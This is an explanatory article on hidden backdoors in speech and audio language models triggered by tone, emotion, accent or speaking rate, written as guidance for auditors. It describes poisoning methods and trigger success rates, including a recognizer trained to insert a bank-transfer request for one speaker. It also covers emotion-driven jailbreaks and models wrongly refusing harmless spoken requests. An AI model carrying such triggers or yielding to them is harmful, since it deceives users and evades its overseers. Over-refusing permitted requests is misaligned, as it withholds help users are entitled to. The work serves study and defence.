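# Tone, emotion, accent and speaking style as triggers for hidden behavior in speech models

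## How speech models take in a voice, and what a hidden trigger is

Speech models are AI systems that take spoken audio as input and respond with text, speech or an action such as making a booking. If someone says "It's eleven o'clock" to a speech model calmly and then angrily, the transcript is the same both times. Whether the model can respond differently to the angry version depends on its design.

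The sentence comes from CREMA-D, a research corpus in which 91 actors repeat twelve sentences in six emotions. Researchers like such recordings because the words stay the same while the voice changes. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2026) estimates that, in speech from television and podcasts, the audio of a sentence holds more than ten times as much information about its emotion or sarcasm as the text alone, at least when earlier context is missing. The audio adds less information about whether the sentence is a question.

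A speech model can also carry a backdoor, a rule someone plants during training that makes the model change its output when a chosen trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. A vocal trigger is one that lies in how someone speaks or in who is speaking. If two recordings contain the same words but only one contains the vocal trigger, their transcripts are the same, so a reviewer who reads only the transcripts can't tell which recording has it.

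### Two designs, and what each keeps of the voice

In a cascaded system, a speech recognizer turns the audio into text, a separate text model reads that text and decides what to do, and a last stage may turn the answer back into speech. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this "chained" pipeline to anyone who wants to store the transcript or run policy checks before the agent answers. The text model receives only the words, such as "It's eleven o'clock", without the speaker's anger, pace, accent or identity, except where these cause recognition errors. So tampering with the text model cannot give it a vocal trigger.

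The recognizer, however, works on the sound. Its encoder, the component that turns a waveform into numerical representations, retains much information that never reaches the transcript. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, tested this in Whisper-large-v2, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI. They took recordings of the same utterances in seven speaking styles (whispering, laughing, sad and so on) and trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the model's internal representations, to identify the style. On speakers outside its training set, the probe's accuracy rose from about 50% in the first layer to more than 80% in the last ones, compared with 14.3% for guessing. In contrast, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that speaker identity becomes harder to decode toward the later layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, though accuracy stays above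 the baseline in every layer. A tampered recognizer could therefore use the information in its encoder to write a different transcript for an angry speaker. An auditor reading the transcript would see the altered words but no sign that the speaker's voice had caused them.

An audio language model gives its language model representations of the sound itself instead of a transcript. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an encoder, a connector that maps the encoder's output into the language model's input space, and the language model. In the small system that Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) analyzed in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, the connector is a three-layer network, and the language model receives the converted audio joined to a written instruction, such as a question about the speaker's emotion. Some models compress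 audio into discrete tokens, which are units from a fixed set, and this can lose vocal detail. Continuous representations keep more of the voice and, as Luo and colleagues point out, give an attacker more to exploit.

Products now mix the designs. Besides the chained pipeline and a single speech-to-speech model, OpenAI offers GPT-Live, in which a live model holds the conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. An auditor has to find out what the live model sends to the backend. If it sends only text, the backend receives no audio, like the text model in a cascade, and a vocal trigger would have to be in the live model.

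Other developers have dropped the encoder. Google's Gemma-4-12B cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond frames and passes each one through a single linear projection into the language model. This design almost guarantees that speaking rate is preserved, because a three-second sentence takes up 75 positions in the model's input and the same sentence spoken over six seconds takes up 150. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) trained probes on all 48 layers to look for other vocal features. A probe picked the right speaker from a known set 99.7% of the time at layer 6, but only 1.6% of the time by layer 24 and at about chance in the last layer. Probes could still identify the speaker's recorded gender almost perfectly through the last layer.

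The probes identified accent poorly. The best probe for eight dialect regions scored 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.035 for always naming the most common region. The corpus consists of short read sentences, which may contain little regional variation, so the low score is weak evidence that such models miss accents. *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled set-up. It pairs accented and standard English recordings that have identical transcripts, and adds pairs of different speakers with the same accent, so that one person's voice is not mistaken for an accent.

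A low probe score for speaker identity in the last layer is weak evidence against a backdoor, because the backdoor could detect the speaker at layer 6 and pass on only a yes-or-no signal.

### How emotion travels through the layers

Koduru and colleagues also probed three audio language models for the seven speaking styles. In each model, the probe's accuracy peaked late in the encoder, at 82 to 85%. In Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, both from Alibaba, it was still 78 to 81% after the connector, and 79% and 74%, respectively, at the end of the language model. In the third model, Chroma, it ended at about 60%. When the researchers asked each model to describe the speaker's tone, Qwen2-Audio was right 19.7% of the time, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7%.

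Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted Qwen2.5-Omni as wrong when it called sad speech "sleepy", but most of it looks real. The researchers credit Qwen2.5-Omni's better result to its training, which included producing speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the two Qwen models also have different connectors, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Speech models can carry information about a voice that they underuse in their answers, and editing that information can change the answers. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four models on recordings with matched words and different emotion or intonation. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, they could read the right category from the late layers of the language model. In seven of the eleven, the answers made less use of the voice than of the same cue written out in text. Peng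 and Nuchged then edited the internal signal at the layer where it was clearest, and every edit moved the answers in the predicted direction. The edits pushed a model toward a category but did not restore its accuracy.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) formalizes the mismatch. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to a task. The "acoustic surplus" is I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), where I measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. When the surplus is near zero, as in sorting news stories by topic, an audio language model should behave like a cascade containing the same language model. Ultravox came very close, scoring 0.93 for agreement with its matched cascade, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The surplus is large for emotion recognition, and pitch and loudness were still partly readable in Ultravox's last layers, yet erasing them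 from its internal state lowered its accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points.

In an audit, a model's ordinary behavior is a bad guide to what it could react to. A model may show no reaction to anger in any normal test because nothing in its training linked anger to an answer, but further training can create that link.

In *Subliminal Prosody Learning*, Koduru, Alharthi and colleagues studied how far the effects of such training spread. They added small adapters to a few layers of three audio language models and trained only the adapters to classify emotion. Each layer reads from a running signal and adds to it, so a change in one layer reaches the layers after it. In the layers without adapters, probes for emotion improved by an average of 32.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 22.0 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 13.6 in MOSS-Audio-4B. Only Qwen2.5-Omni's replies changed significantly. Their measured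 sensitivity to prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and loudness of speech) rose by 1.03 for happy speech, 0.48 for sad speech and hardly at all for neutral speech, though nobody had trained the model to reply with empathy.

Koduru and colleagues see signs of a threshold below which better internal information about emotion does not change the replies, but three models are weak evidence for one. The evidence that the effects of training spread to other layers is stronger. Emotion can therefore become readable in layers that were not themselves trained, so an auditor who finds a few altered layers may find the consequences in later ones. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) suggests starting with layers 0 to 6 of the language model, where vocal cues were easiest to decode in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio.

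### What counts as a backdoor

Write x for a recording, g for the model as it would be without tampering, and f for the tampered model. Let T be a change to the voice, such as turning calm speech into angry speech. A backdoor with a vocal trigger meets three conditions:

- f(x) ≈ g(x) on recordings without the trigger, so the model passes ordinary tests.
- f(T(x)) = y*, where y* is the output the attacker chose.
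- x and T(x) contain the same words.

*Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states the first two conditions for audio language models and triggers of any kind. The third condition requires the trigger to be vocal. The chosen output y* can be a fixed phrase or an answer to a request that the model should refuse. It can also depend on x. For example, in *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained a recognizer to transcribe one person correctly except for inserting or removing a "not".

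Audio triggers come in three kinds, and papers do not always sort them the same way.

*Added sounds* are overlaid on the speech. Fortier and colleagues used a 220-millisecond typewriter click. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2026) used everyday sounds and achieved a success rate near 100% after poisoning only 5% of the training samples. An added sound also leaves the words unchanged, but because it is separate from the speech, a filter can in principle remove it.

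*Transformed speech* is a recording of a speaker after someone has altered its speed, volume, accent or timbre with software. The alteration changes the whole signal, so there is no added sound to remove.

*Natural properties of the speaker* need no processing. The target talks as usual, and the voice is the trigger, as in the speaker-activated backdoors of Krčo and colleagues. Here T(x) is the same words spoken by the target. The attacker only has to wait for the target to speak to the model, whereas an attacker who relies on processed audio has to get that audio to the model while it is in use.

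Emotion does not fit neatly into one of these kinds. Lin and colleagues class it with background noise as an "additive" trigger, a faint signal laid over clean speech. That description suits their formula better than a human voice, since an angry speaker changes pitch, timing and loudness all at once. Emotion belongs with transformed speech when software produces it and with natural properties when a caller really is angry. If an attacker trains a trigger on synthetic anger, real anger may or may not activate it, and tests on synthetic clips alone cannot show which.

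A model can react to tone without having a backdoor. Koduru and colleagues played sentences in seven styles to an untampered Qwen2.5-Omni, and its description of the tone varied with the style for more than 99% of them, as it should when someone asks about tone. Untampered models can also react to tone in ways that nobody planned. A difference between f(x) and f(T(x)) is therefore not enough to show a backdoor. A more useful test compares f with g, the same model before the suspect training, and checks whether the new output is a sensible response to the voice. A gentler reply to a sad caller is sensible. Krčo and colleagues, by contrast, taught a recognizer to append a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to one person's transcripts, and nothing about a voice would explain that request.

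Added sounds are easier to judge than tone of voice. Fortier and colleagues found that the click barely moved the internal representation of a recording in an untampered model, so a large shift was suspicious in itself. A clean encoder already separates angry speech from calm speech, so the auditor has to show that the separation is larger than it should be. Without a clean copy of the model or a record of its training, the auditor may be able to say only that the behavior exists.

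### The four numbers in every attack paper

Attack studies report roughly the same quantities under different names. The middle column of the table has an invented worked example, and the last column has published values. The figures from Krčo and colleagues are for one backdoored speech recognizer, Whisper-medium, whose trigger is the actor Judi Dench's voice.

| Measure | Invented case | Published value |
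|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate: share of training examples with the trigger and the attacker's label | 500 of 10,000 clips = 5% | 5% (Lin and colleagues) |
| Trigger success rate: share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output | 180 of 200 clips = 90% | 90.2% (Krčo and colleagues) |
| False activation rate: share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway | 4 of 200 clips = 2% | 1.7% (Krčo and colleagues) |
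| Clean performance: quality on ordinary inputs, before and after tampering | 3.5% of words wrong, then 4.2% | 3.46%, then 4.15% (Krčo and colleagues) |

These numbers depend on which recordings are used for testing. The 4.15% comes from LibriSpeech, a corpus that the attackers had also used in training. On FLEURS, which they had not used, the same model's word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) rose from 6.69% to 13.24%, which a careful buyer would notice. The false activation rate varies even more between corpora. A backdoored version of the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni produced the attacker's phrase on 3.8% of clips from other speakers in one corpus and 26.1% in another.

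"Clean performance" also means different things in different papers. Lin and colleagues use it to mean the share of harmful requests that the model refuses when no trigger is present, so a score of 99% doesn't measure how well the model transcribes or answers questions. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) uses classification accuracy, which fell from 86.99% to 84.63% on average over 16 pairings of dataset and model. The same paper found that a higher poisoning rate makes the trigger more reliable, but past a moderate level clean accuracy drops sharply, which can help an auditor detect the attack.

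A low false activation rate can still mean many false activations. If ten out of 10,000 calls came from the target, then at the published rates the backdoor would activate on about nine of the target's calls and about 170 of everyone else's. Someone reviewing the odd outputs would find that most came from other callers, and might conclude that the model has a random fault.

### Who could plant one

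An attacker who only supplies data has the least control. They add altered recordings with false labels to a training set, and the developer trains the model on it. Lin and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker, who has access to some training data but can't change the model's structure or training objective. Poisoning 5% of their safety data was enough for some vocal triggers to work every time in three models.

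Someone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a new purpose) can choose the training objective as well as the data. Krčo and colleagues consider a compromised provider, a malicious insider or a corrupted later stage of training. Their attacker needs only some public recordings of the target and never touches the audio that the victim later sends.

The risk from the publisher of a reused component is harder to assess. Developers routinely build audio language models from components that others have released. Fortier and colleagues tested what happens when one of these has a backdoor. They froze a poisoned encoder and trained the connector and language model around it on clean data. The backdoor survived in emotion recognition, where the trigger worked 63.5% of the time, but failed in transcription and in predicting age and gender. When the poisoned component was instead the connector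 or the language model, the trigger worked 19.1% and 17.2% of the time on emotion, close to the one-in-six rate of guessing among the corpus's emotions, and never on transcription. Keeping one component clean did not prevent the backdoor when the other two were trained on poisoned data. The trigger still worked at least 84% of the time, whichever component was clean.

All these component tests used the typewriter click as the trigger. A clean encoder hardly registers a click but registers anger very well, so a vocal trigger might survive retraining better than the click did. Alternatively, the clean data might overwrite a vocal trigger sooner, because that data is full of ordinary angry speech with correct labels.

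## Measuring how an untampered model reacts to tone and accent

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open audio language model with no known tampering, gave harmful answers to 3.27% of harmful requests spoken in a neutral voice and 8.01% of those spoken in an angry one. An auditor who found similar rates in a suspect model could therefore mistake an ordinary reaction to tone for a weak backdoor.

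An audit therefore needs a baseline measurement of how much an untampered model's behavior changes when only the voice changes. A planted trigger that works every time, like some in Lin and colleagues' study, would stand out against a baseline of five percentage points, but one that works 10% of the time might not. The baseline should cover refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers, because an attacker could plant a trigger for either.

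### How much emotion changes harmful answers

Feng and colleagues used a speech synthesizer to read aloud the 520 written requests for harmful content in AdvBench, a standard collection. It read each request neutrally and in five emotions at three intensities. The synthesizer imitated actors' recordings from CREMA-D while keeping the speaker the same. The researchers remade a clip if fewer than three people agreed on its emotion and intensity. They played the 8,320 clips to ten models, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and contained harmful information. The table shows their results for six of the models.

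| Model | Harmful answers, neutral voice | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 0.13% (angry) | 0.38% (sad) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.54% | 1.15% (angry) | 2.76% (sad) |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 3.08% | 2.76% (angry) | 4.81% (disgusted) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.27% | 3.14% (sad) | 8.01% (angry) |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.23% | 21.73% (fearful) | 34.23% (neutral) |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.88% | 70.77% (angry) | 81.03% (disgusted) |

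The emotion that produced the most harmful answers varied by model. Anger produced the most in MiniCPM-o-2.6 and the fewest in Qwen2-Audio, so an auditor can't use one model's baseline for another. Some of the differences between emotions could be due to chance. For Gemini-2.0-flash, the difference between neutral and disgusted speech is 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the data) of roughly −0.1 to 3.6, which includes zero.

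The result also depends on the measure. When the voice was angry instead of neutral, the share of SALMONN 7B's answers without a refusal phrase rose from 82.69% to 91.28%, but the share of harmful answers fell from 34.23% to 22.31%. A tester who searched only for phrases such as "I am sorry" would have concluded that anger made this model less safe.

Feng and colleagues expected stronger emotion to have a stronger effect. To check, they took the emotion with the highest rate of harmful answers in each model and compared its three intensities. The rate peaked at medium intensity in five models, at low intensity in two and at high intensity in two, and it was flat in Qwen2.5-Omni. They conclude that medium intensity often poses the greatest risk. The pattern is fragile, though. In Qwen2-Audio, the peak is 18 harmful answers out of 520, compared with 12 and 13 at the other two intensities, and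 in SALMONN 13B, disgust had its lowest rate at medium intensity.

Intensity had the clearest effect on MiniCPM-o-2.6. Its rate for angry speech was 3.46% at low intensity, 3.65% at medium and 16.92% at high, so a tester who used only mild anger would have missed almost all of the increase.

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller control experiment in which a synthesizer read plain harmful requests in a neutral and an urgent tone. The rate of harmful answers was higher with the urgent tone in both models tested, at 1.6% versus 1.0% in GPT-4o Realtime and 5.6% versus 4.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The benchmark has 300 requests by their count, so the difference is about two harmful answers in GPT-4o Realtime and four in Gemini 2.0 Flash. They read the increase as a sign that delivery alone can work as an attack, but the results are just as compatible with no effect.

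Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, report a much larger effect. They synthesized 100 harmful requests in six deliveries with the words fixed, and kept 95 requests after discarding some for problems such as transcription errors. An answer counted as harmful only if at least two of three automatic judges agreed and it contained more than 50 tokens (roughly, word pieces) beyond any refusal. These are the results for Qwen2-Audio:

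| Delivery | Harmful answers out of 95 | Words per minute | Pitch variance, neutral = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Panic | 38 | 185 | 2.4 |
| Anger | 35 | 175 | 1.8 |
| Fast | 32 | 235 | 1.1 |
| Commanding | 29 | 140 | 0.9 |
| Whisper | 28 | 120 | 0.4 |

Panicked and whispered speech have little in common acoustically, yet both raised the count at least sevenfold. The model may therefore be reacting to anything unlike ordinary speech rather than to emotion in particular. Qian and Li offer a similar explanation, that intense speech may have been rare in the model's safety training.

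They acknowledge a confound in their commanding delivery. The other five deliveries use one synthetic female voice, but it could not go low enough to sound commanding, so they switched to a male voice. The effect of the delivery on the 29 harmful answers therefore can't be separated from the effect of the speaker. Without the commanding clips, 40 of the 95 requests still got a harmful answer in at least one delivery, compared with 44 across all six.

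The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%) in at least one of six deliveries, compared with 2.1% for a single neutral attempt. But if each attempt had an independent 2.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, six attempts would produce at least one for 12% of the requests even if tone made no difference. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so 12% is probably too high, but repetition could still account for much of the increase.

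### Harmless requests that models refuse

Tone can also change how often a model refuses requests it should answer. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) paired speech that sounds harmful by itself with background sound that makes it innocent, such as the sound of a game, a sports event or an emergency response. It varied the speaker's emotion, speed and gender while keeping the words and background the same.

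Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of these requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice, 44.5% in a happy voice and 45.5% in a fearful one. Gemini-2.5 wrongly refused least often when the voice was neutral, at 65.8%, compared with 68.5% for happy speech and 67.3% for fearful speech. Faster speech made Gemini-2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse less often.

Yang and colleagues find no consistent pattern across models, and they suspect that current models don't perceive such details well enough to react to them. Chance could also explain the differences. They don't report how many clips each figure is based on, but the benchmark's total of 3,000 would be consistent with six versions of 500 clips each. If that is right, and the versions are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-Omni's 5.3-point gap between neutral and happy speech is about −0.9 to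 11.5 points, which includes zero.

The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) could matter far more than the voice. A prompt that stressed safety pushed the rate of wrong refusals as high as 100% in some cases. Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, made little difference. Qwen2-Audio's rate of wrong refusals stayed between 17.2% and 19.2% at every setting. An auditor who compares a suspect model with a clean one has to use the same system prompt and temperature for both, or they may mistake an effect of the settings for a difference between the models.

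### Why two studies of the same model disagree

Two studies of Qwen2-Audio report fairly close rates of harmful answers for neutral speech but very different rates for angry speech. Feng and colleagues found 1.54% for neutral speech and 1.15% for angry speech, while Qian and Li found 4.2% and 36.8%. An auditor's judgment of a suspect model would therefore depend heavily on which study the baseline came from.

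Sample size does not explain the conflict. Qian and Li used only 95 requests, but they found a difference of 32.6 points between angry and neutral speech, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 43. Feng and colleagues' low rate comes from 1,560 angry clips.

Model strength explains some of the variation between models. Feng and colleagues found that emotion changed the rate by less than five points in each of the six models that were safest overall, and by more than ten in the two SALMONN models. The effect Qian and Li found is also smaller in GPT-4o than in Qwen2-Audio. But model strength can't explain why two results for the same model differ.

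Qian and Li's scoring rule seems to be stricter than Feng and colleagues'. For SALMONN, Qian and Li report harmful answers to only 5.1 to 7.2% of requests in the text and neutral-speech controls, while Feng and colleagues report 34% and 73% for neutral speech in the model's two sizes. A stricter rule should have lowered Qian and Li's rate for anger, so the difference in scoring makes the conflict harder to explain.

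The wording of the requests probably had a small effect. Qian and Li took requests from AdvBench and a second collection, and success varied by topic. Even for hate speech, the least affected topic, 4 of 14 requests drew a harmful answer in at least one delivery. In a separate test, they wrapped the requests in urgent, angry or authoritative wording and had the synthesizer read them flatly. The model gave 11 harmful answers out of 95, well below the 35 for neutral wording in an angry voice.

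Synthetic speech is a more plausible explanation, because the two teams used different synthesizers. Feng and colleagues' system imitated recordings of human actors, and listeners checked the emotion. Qian and Li used the style settings of a commercial system and checked pitch, loudness and speed. An artifact of those settings, rather than the anger, might have weakened the model's refusals. However, when three people recorded 20 of the requests in a panicked voice, 25 of the 60 recordings (41.7%) drew harmful answers, about the same as the 40% for synthetic panic. This makes a fault in the synthesizer less likely, but Qian and Li give no matching figure for neutral human speech, so we can't separate the effect of panic from the effect of using a human recording.

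Another difference is the text that went with the audio. Feng and colleagues added a written prompt telling the model to respond to the speech, whereas Qian and Li describe an attacker who supplies only audio. A system prompt changed refusals a lot in AOR-Bench, so a written instruction might have steadied Qwen2-Audio's refusals here. Playing one team's clips with the other team's prompt would test this. Until someone does, it is safest for auditors to measure the baseline with the product's exact prompt.

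### A refusal signal that weakens with tone

Qian and Li also looked inside Qwen2-Audio for what changes when the voice does. They used a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal representations that is associated with refusing. Researchers usually find one by subtracting averages:

r = average internal state for refused requests − average internal state for answered requests

The projection of a new request's internal state h onto this direction, h·r/‖r‖, then shows how strongly the state points toward refusal.

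Harmful requests spoken neutrally had an average projection of +0.42. The average fell to −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for commanding speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. A related measure, the similarity between the model's internal state for a request and its average state for refusals, dropped from 0.92 to 0.65 for emotional speech. The result for commanding speech is again confounded by a change of speaker.

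Other experiments provide evidence that such directions affect behavior. Yang and colleagues subtracted a refusal direction from the internal states of three open models, which reduced wrong refusals but also removed some correct ones. Qian and Li intervened more narrowly, on one attention head, a small component that moves information between positions in the input. Restoring the head's activity to a benign state made harmful answers less frequent, while random replacements left them about as frequent as before.

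The paper calls these findings exploratory, and the projection is not yet a reliable gauge of how likely the model is to refuse. Fast speech had a higher projection than commanding speech, which should mean more refusals, but it drew slightly more harmful answers (32 against 29). The measurements also come from a separate set of 200 examples in a single model.

A speaker's tone can weaken the refusal signal even in an untampered model, so an auditor has to compare any drop in a suspect model with the drop in a clean copy.

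### Accent and gender

Synthetic voices cause even more trouble in research on accents. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) played the AdvBench requests to five models in two kinds of accented English. Their "natural" accents came from synthetic voices trained on the English of places such as Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore. Their "synthetic" accents came from voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, that read English text. Harmful answers averaged 2.54% for the natural accents and 11.42% for the synthetic ones, compared with 2.02% for American English.

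The regional accents thus made almost no difference on average. The higher rate for the other group may come from the accent, or from poor synthesis of a language the synthesizer was not built for. The two groups contain different accents, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Room acoustics had a far bigger effect than either. With added reverberation, the rate for the Kenyan voice rose by 57.25 points to 61.25% in one model, MERaLiON. Recordings of two accents from rooms with different echo could therefore show a large difference unrelated to accent.

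Tests with real voices found less. In *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), volunteers recorded harmful or stereotyped statements, and the researchers played each one to eight models with a short written question. They ranked the answers on a four-level scale: safe, safe only because the model had misunderstood, controversial, and unsafe.

Six of the eight models gave non-native speakers of English significantly worse results than native speakers. The effect was negligible in three of the six, small in Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and medium in GPT-realtime-2, where the rank-biserial correlation was 0.346. This means that if you pick one answer to a non-native speaker and one to a native speaker at random, the chance that the non-native speaker's answer is worse is 34.6 percentage points higher than the chance that it is better.

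In GPT-realtime-2, the gap came mainly from answers that were harmless because the model had misunderstood the request. An auditor who saw only that accent changed the score might suspect a hidden rule when the model was mishearing people. The comparison also used the voices of just 18 people, so unclear recordings from one or two of them could account for part of the gap.

Savoldi and colleagues found small but significant gender differences in two models. GPT-realtime-2 gave worse results for men, and Phi-4-Multimodal for women. In AOR-Bench, Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice, while MiMo-V2-Omni wrongly refused 48.1% and 41.7%, respectively. These gaps are larger than those for emotion, but the voices were synthetic, and the particular voice may have mattered more than its gender.

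### Speech models released in late 2026

None of these studies tested GPT-Live, the family of voice models that OpenAI launched in July 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, has run in the voice mode for paying ChatGPT users since 15 October, and that OpenAI opened it to developers in November (*GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放*, 2026).

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live-1 reports safety results for the live model together with the models it delegates to, as in ChatGPT. These results are useful for judging ChatGPT as a whole, but they are a poor baseline for the live model alone, because the model behind it might refuse a request that the live model would have answered. 凤凰网 notes that developers can also connect GPT-Live-1.1 to a backend of their choice, in which case they need a baseline for that combination.

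IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI expanded its testing for the launch with audio-focused evaluations and synthetic tests on self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance on AI, violence and sexual content. A baseline for vocal triggers needs to cover the same request in several voices as well as a range of topics. Many developers publish much less. Savoldi and colleagues found documented safety evaluations for 11 of the 38 instruction-following speech models they examined.

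### Computing a baseline difference

The simplest baseline uses the same requests in two tones. Play each one to the untampered model in a neutral and an angry voice, and record whether the answer is harmful. Here is an invented result for 500 requests:

| | Neutral: harmful | Neutral: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Angry: harmful** | 12 | 23 |
| **Angry: not harmful** | 8 | 457 |

The model gave harmful answers to 35 angry requests (7%) and 20 neutral ones (4%). Only the requests where tone changed the outcome affect the difference. Let b be the number that were harmful only in the angry voice (23), c the number harmful only in the neutral voice (8), and n the number of requests (500). Then:

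- difference = (b − c)/n = 15/500 = 3.0 points
- standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(31 − 0.45)/500 = 1.1 points
- 95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error = 0.8 to 5.2 points

So this untampered model probably does react to anger, by somewhere between one and five points.

Published studies often give only the total for each tone. The standard error of the difference between two tones is then √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clips. Qian and Li's counts of 35 and 4 out of 95 give a standard error of 5.4 points, and so the interval of 22 to 43 points given above.

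Suppose the suspect model gives harmful answers to 60 requests only in the angry voice and to 15 only in the neutral voice. Its difference is 9.0 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which is an excess of 6.0 points over the clean model. If the two results are independent, the standard error of that excess is √(1.1² + 1.7²) = 2.0 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10. Tone affects the suspect model more than it should, but this result can't show whether someone planted the effect or ordinary further training caused it. If both models are given the same 500 requests, computing the excess for each request and taking the standard error of their mean is more accurate.

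Testing several tones raises the risk of a false alarm, because one of them may look unusual by chance. An auditor who compares five tones with neutral speech can use 99% intervals instead of 95% ones, which changes the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.58. The clean model's interval for anger then widens to 0.2–5.8 points, which barely excludes zero.

These formulas work badly when harmful answers are very rare. If a model gives none in 500 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 500). A test with only 95 requests and the same proportions as in the table would have a margin of about five points either way, too wide to detect the three-point reaction to anger.

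## Choosing which vocal features to test: emotion, speed, accent and volume

An auditor can't test every way of saying a request. Five emotions at three intensities, combined with four speeds and four accents, give 240 versions of one sentence. Published attacks can help an auditor decide where to start, because they show which vocal features models readily learn as triggers. Most of these attacks target small speech classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, such as a spoken command or the speaker's name. For audio language models, the most direct comparison of emotion, speed, accent and volume comes from Lin and colleagues, so their numbers should be checked most carefully.

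### From converted voices to emotion

The early attacks changed the sound of the voice. *Fake the Real* (2023) used voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like a different speaker while keeping the words. The attacker converts some training clips to one chosen voice and gives them a false label. The trained classifier then assigns that label to other clips in that voice. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) added a way to select several distinct voices, so one model could contain several backdoors. It also introduced a pitch trigger, which raises the pitch of a clip and then inserts a short high-pitched sound. Because the trigger combines both changes, the attack's success doesn't show that raising the pitch alone would have worked.

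Other researchers altered the style of a recording. *SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Koffas and co-workers ran speech through digital music effects such as pitch shift, reverberation and chorus. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) altered rhythm, partly because voice conversion requires the attacker to train a conversion model first. According to *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), the rhythm attack changes the speaking rate but leaves the speaker's pitch and timbre (the quality that makes a voice recognizable) unchanged. This attack is the closest forerunner of the speed trigger that Lin and colleagues later tried on larger models.

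Two attacks from 2024 used emotion. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) attacked speaker identification, the task of naming who is talking. They used existing collections of sentences recorded in several emotions, rather than conversion software. They chose one emotion as the trigger and one speaker as the target, and relabeled the recordings in that emotion as the target speaker. They then deleted some of the relabeled recordings to reach a poisoning rate of 5% or 10%.

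Their data came from the English and Chinese halves of the Emotional Speech Database (17,500 recordings each, from ten speakers in five emotions) and from RAVDESS (1,440 spoken recordings from 24 actors in eight emotions). They trained three networks from scratch: X-vectors (4.6 million parameters), ResNet (15.4 million) and ECAPA-TDNN (20.4 million). The table shows how often the trigger worked at a 10% poisoning rate when the target was a male speaker.

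| Network | Language | Least effective emotion | Most effective emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-vectors | English | 52.4% (happy) | 70.7% (sad) |
| X-vectors | Chinese | 65.4% (happy) | 89.1% (neutral) |
| ResNet | English | 77.6% (happy) | 93.8% (sad) |
| ECAPA-TDNN | English | 82.0% (happy) | 94.0% (sad) |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Chinese | 85.5% (surprised) | 98.7% (neutral) |

The highest success rate was 98.9%, for a female target in ECAPA-TDNN with neutral Chinese speech as the trigger, and that model still identified 99.9% of clean recordings correctly. Clean accuracy was at least 86.4% in every combination. The smallest network learned the trigger least reliably, and halving the poisoning rate sharply reduced its success rate, to a range of 18.2–51.2% with English speech and a male target. The target's gender made no measurable difference (p = 0.93).

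The attack was much weaker on RAVDESS, and in some cases it never worked at a 5% poisoning rate. Schoof and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size. The counts are consistent with that explanation, since 5% of the training set is about 50 recordings for RAVDESS and roughly 500 for each half of the larger database. The number of poisoned recordings may therefore matter as much as their share of the training set.

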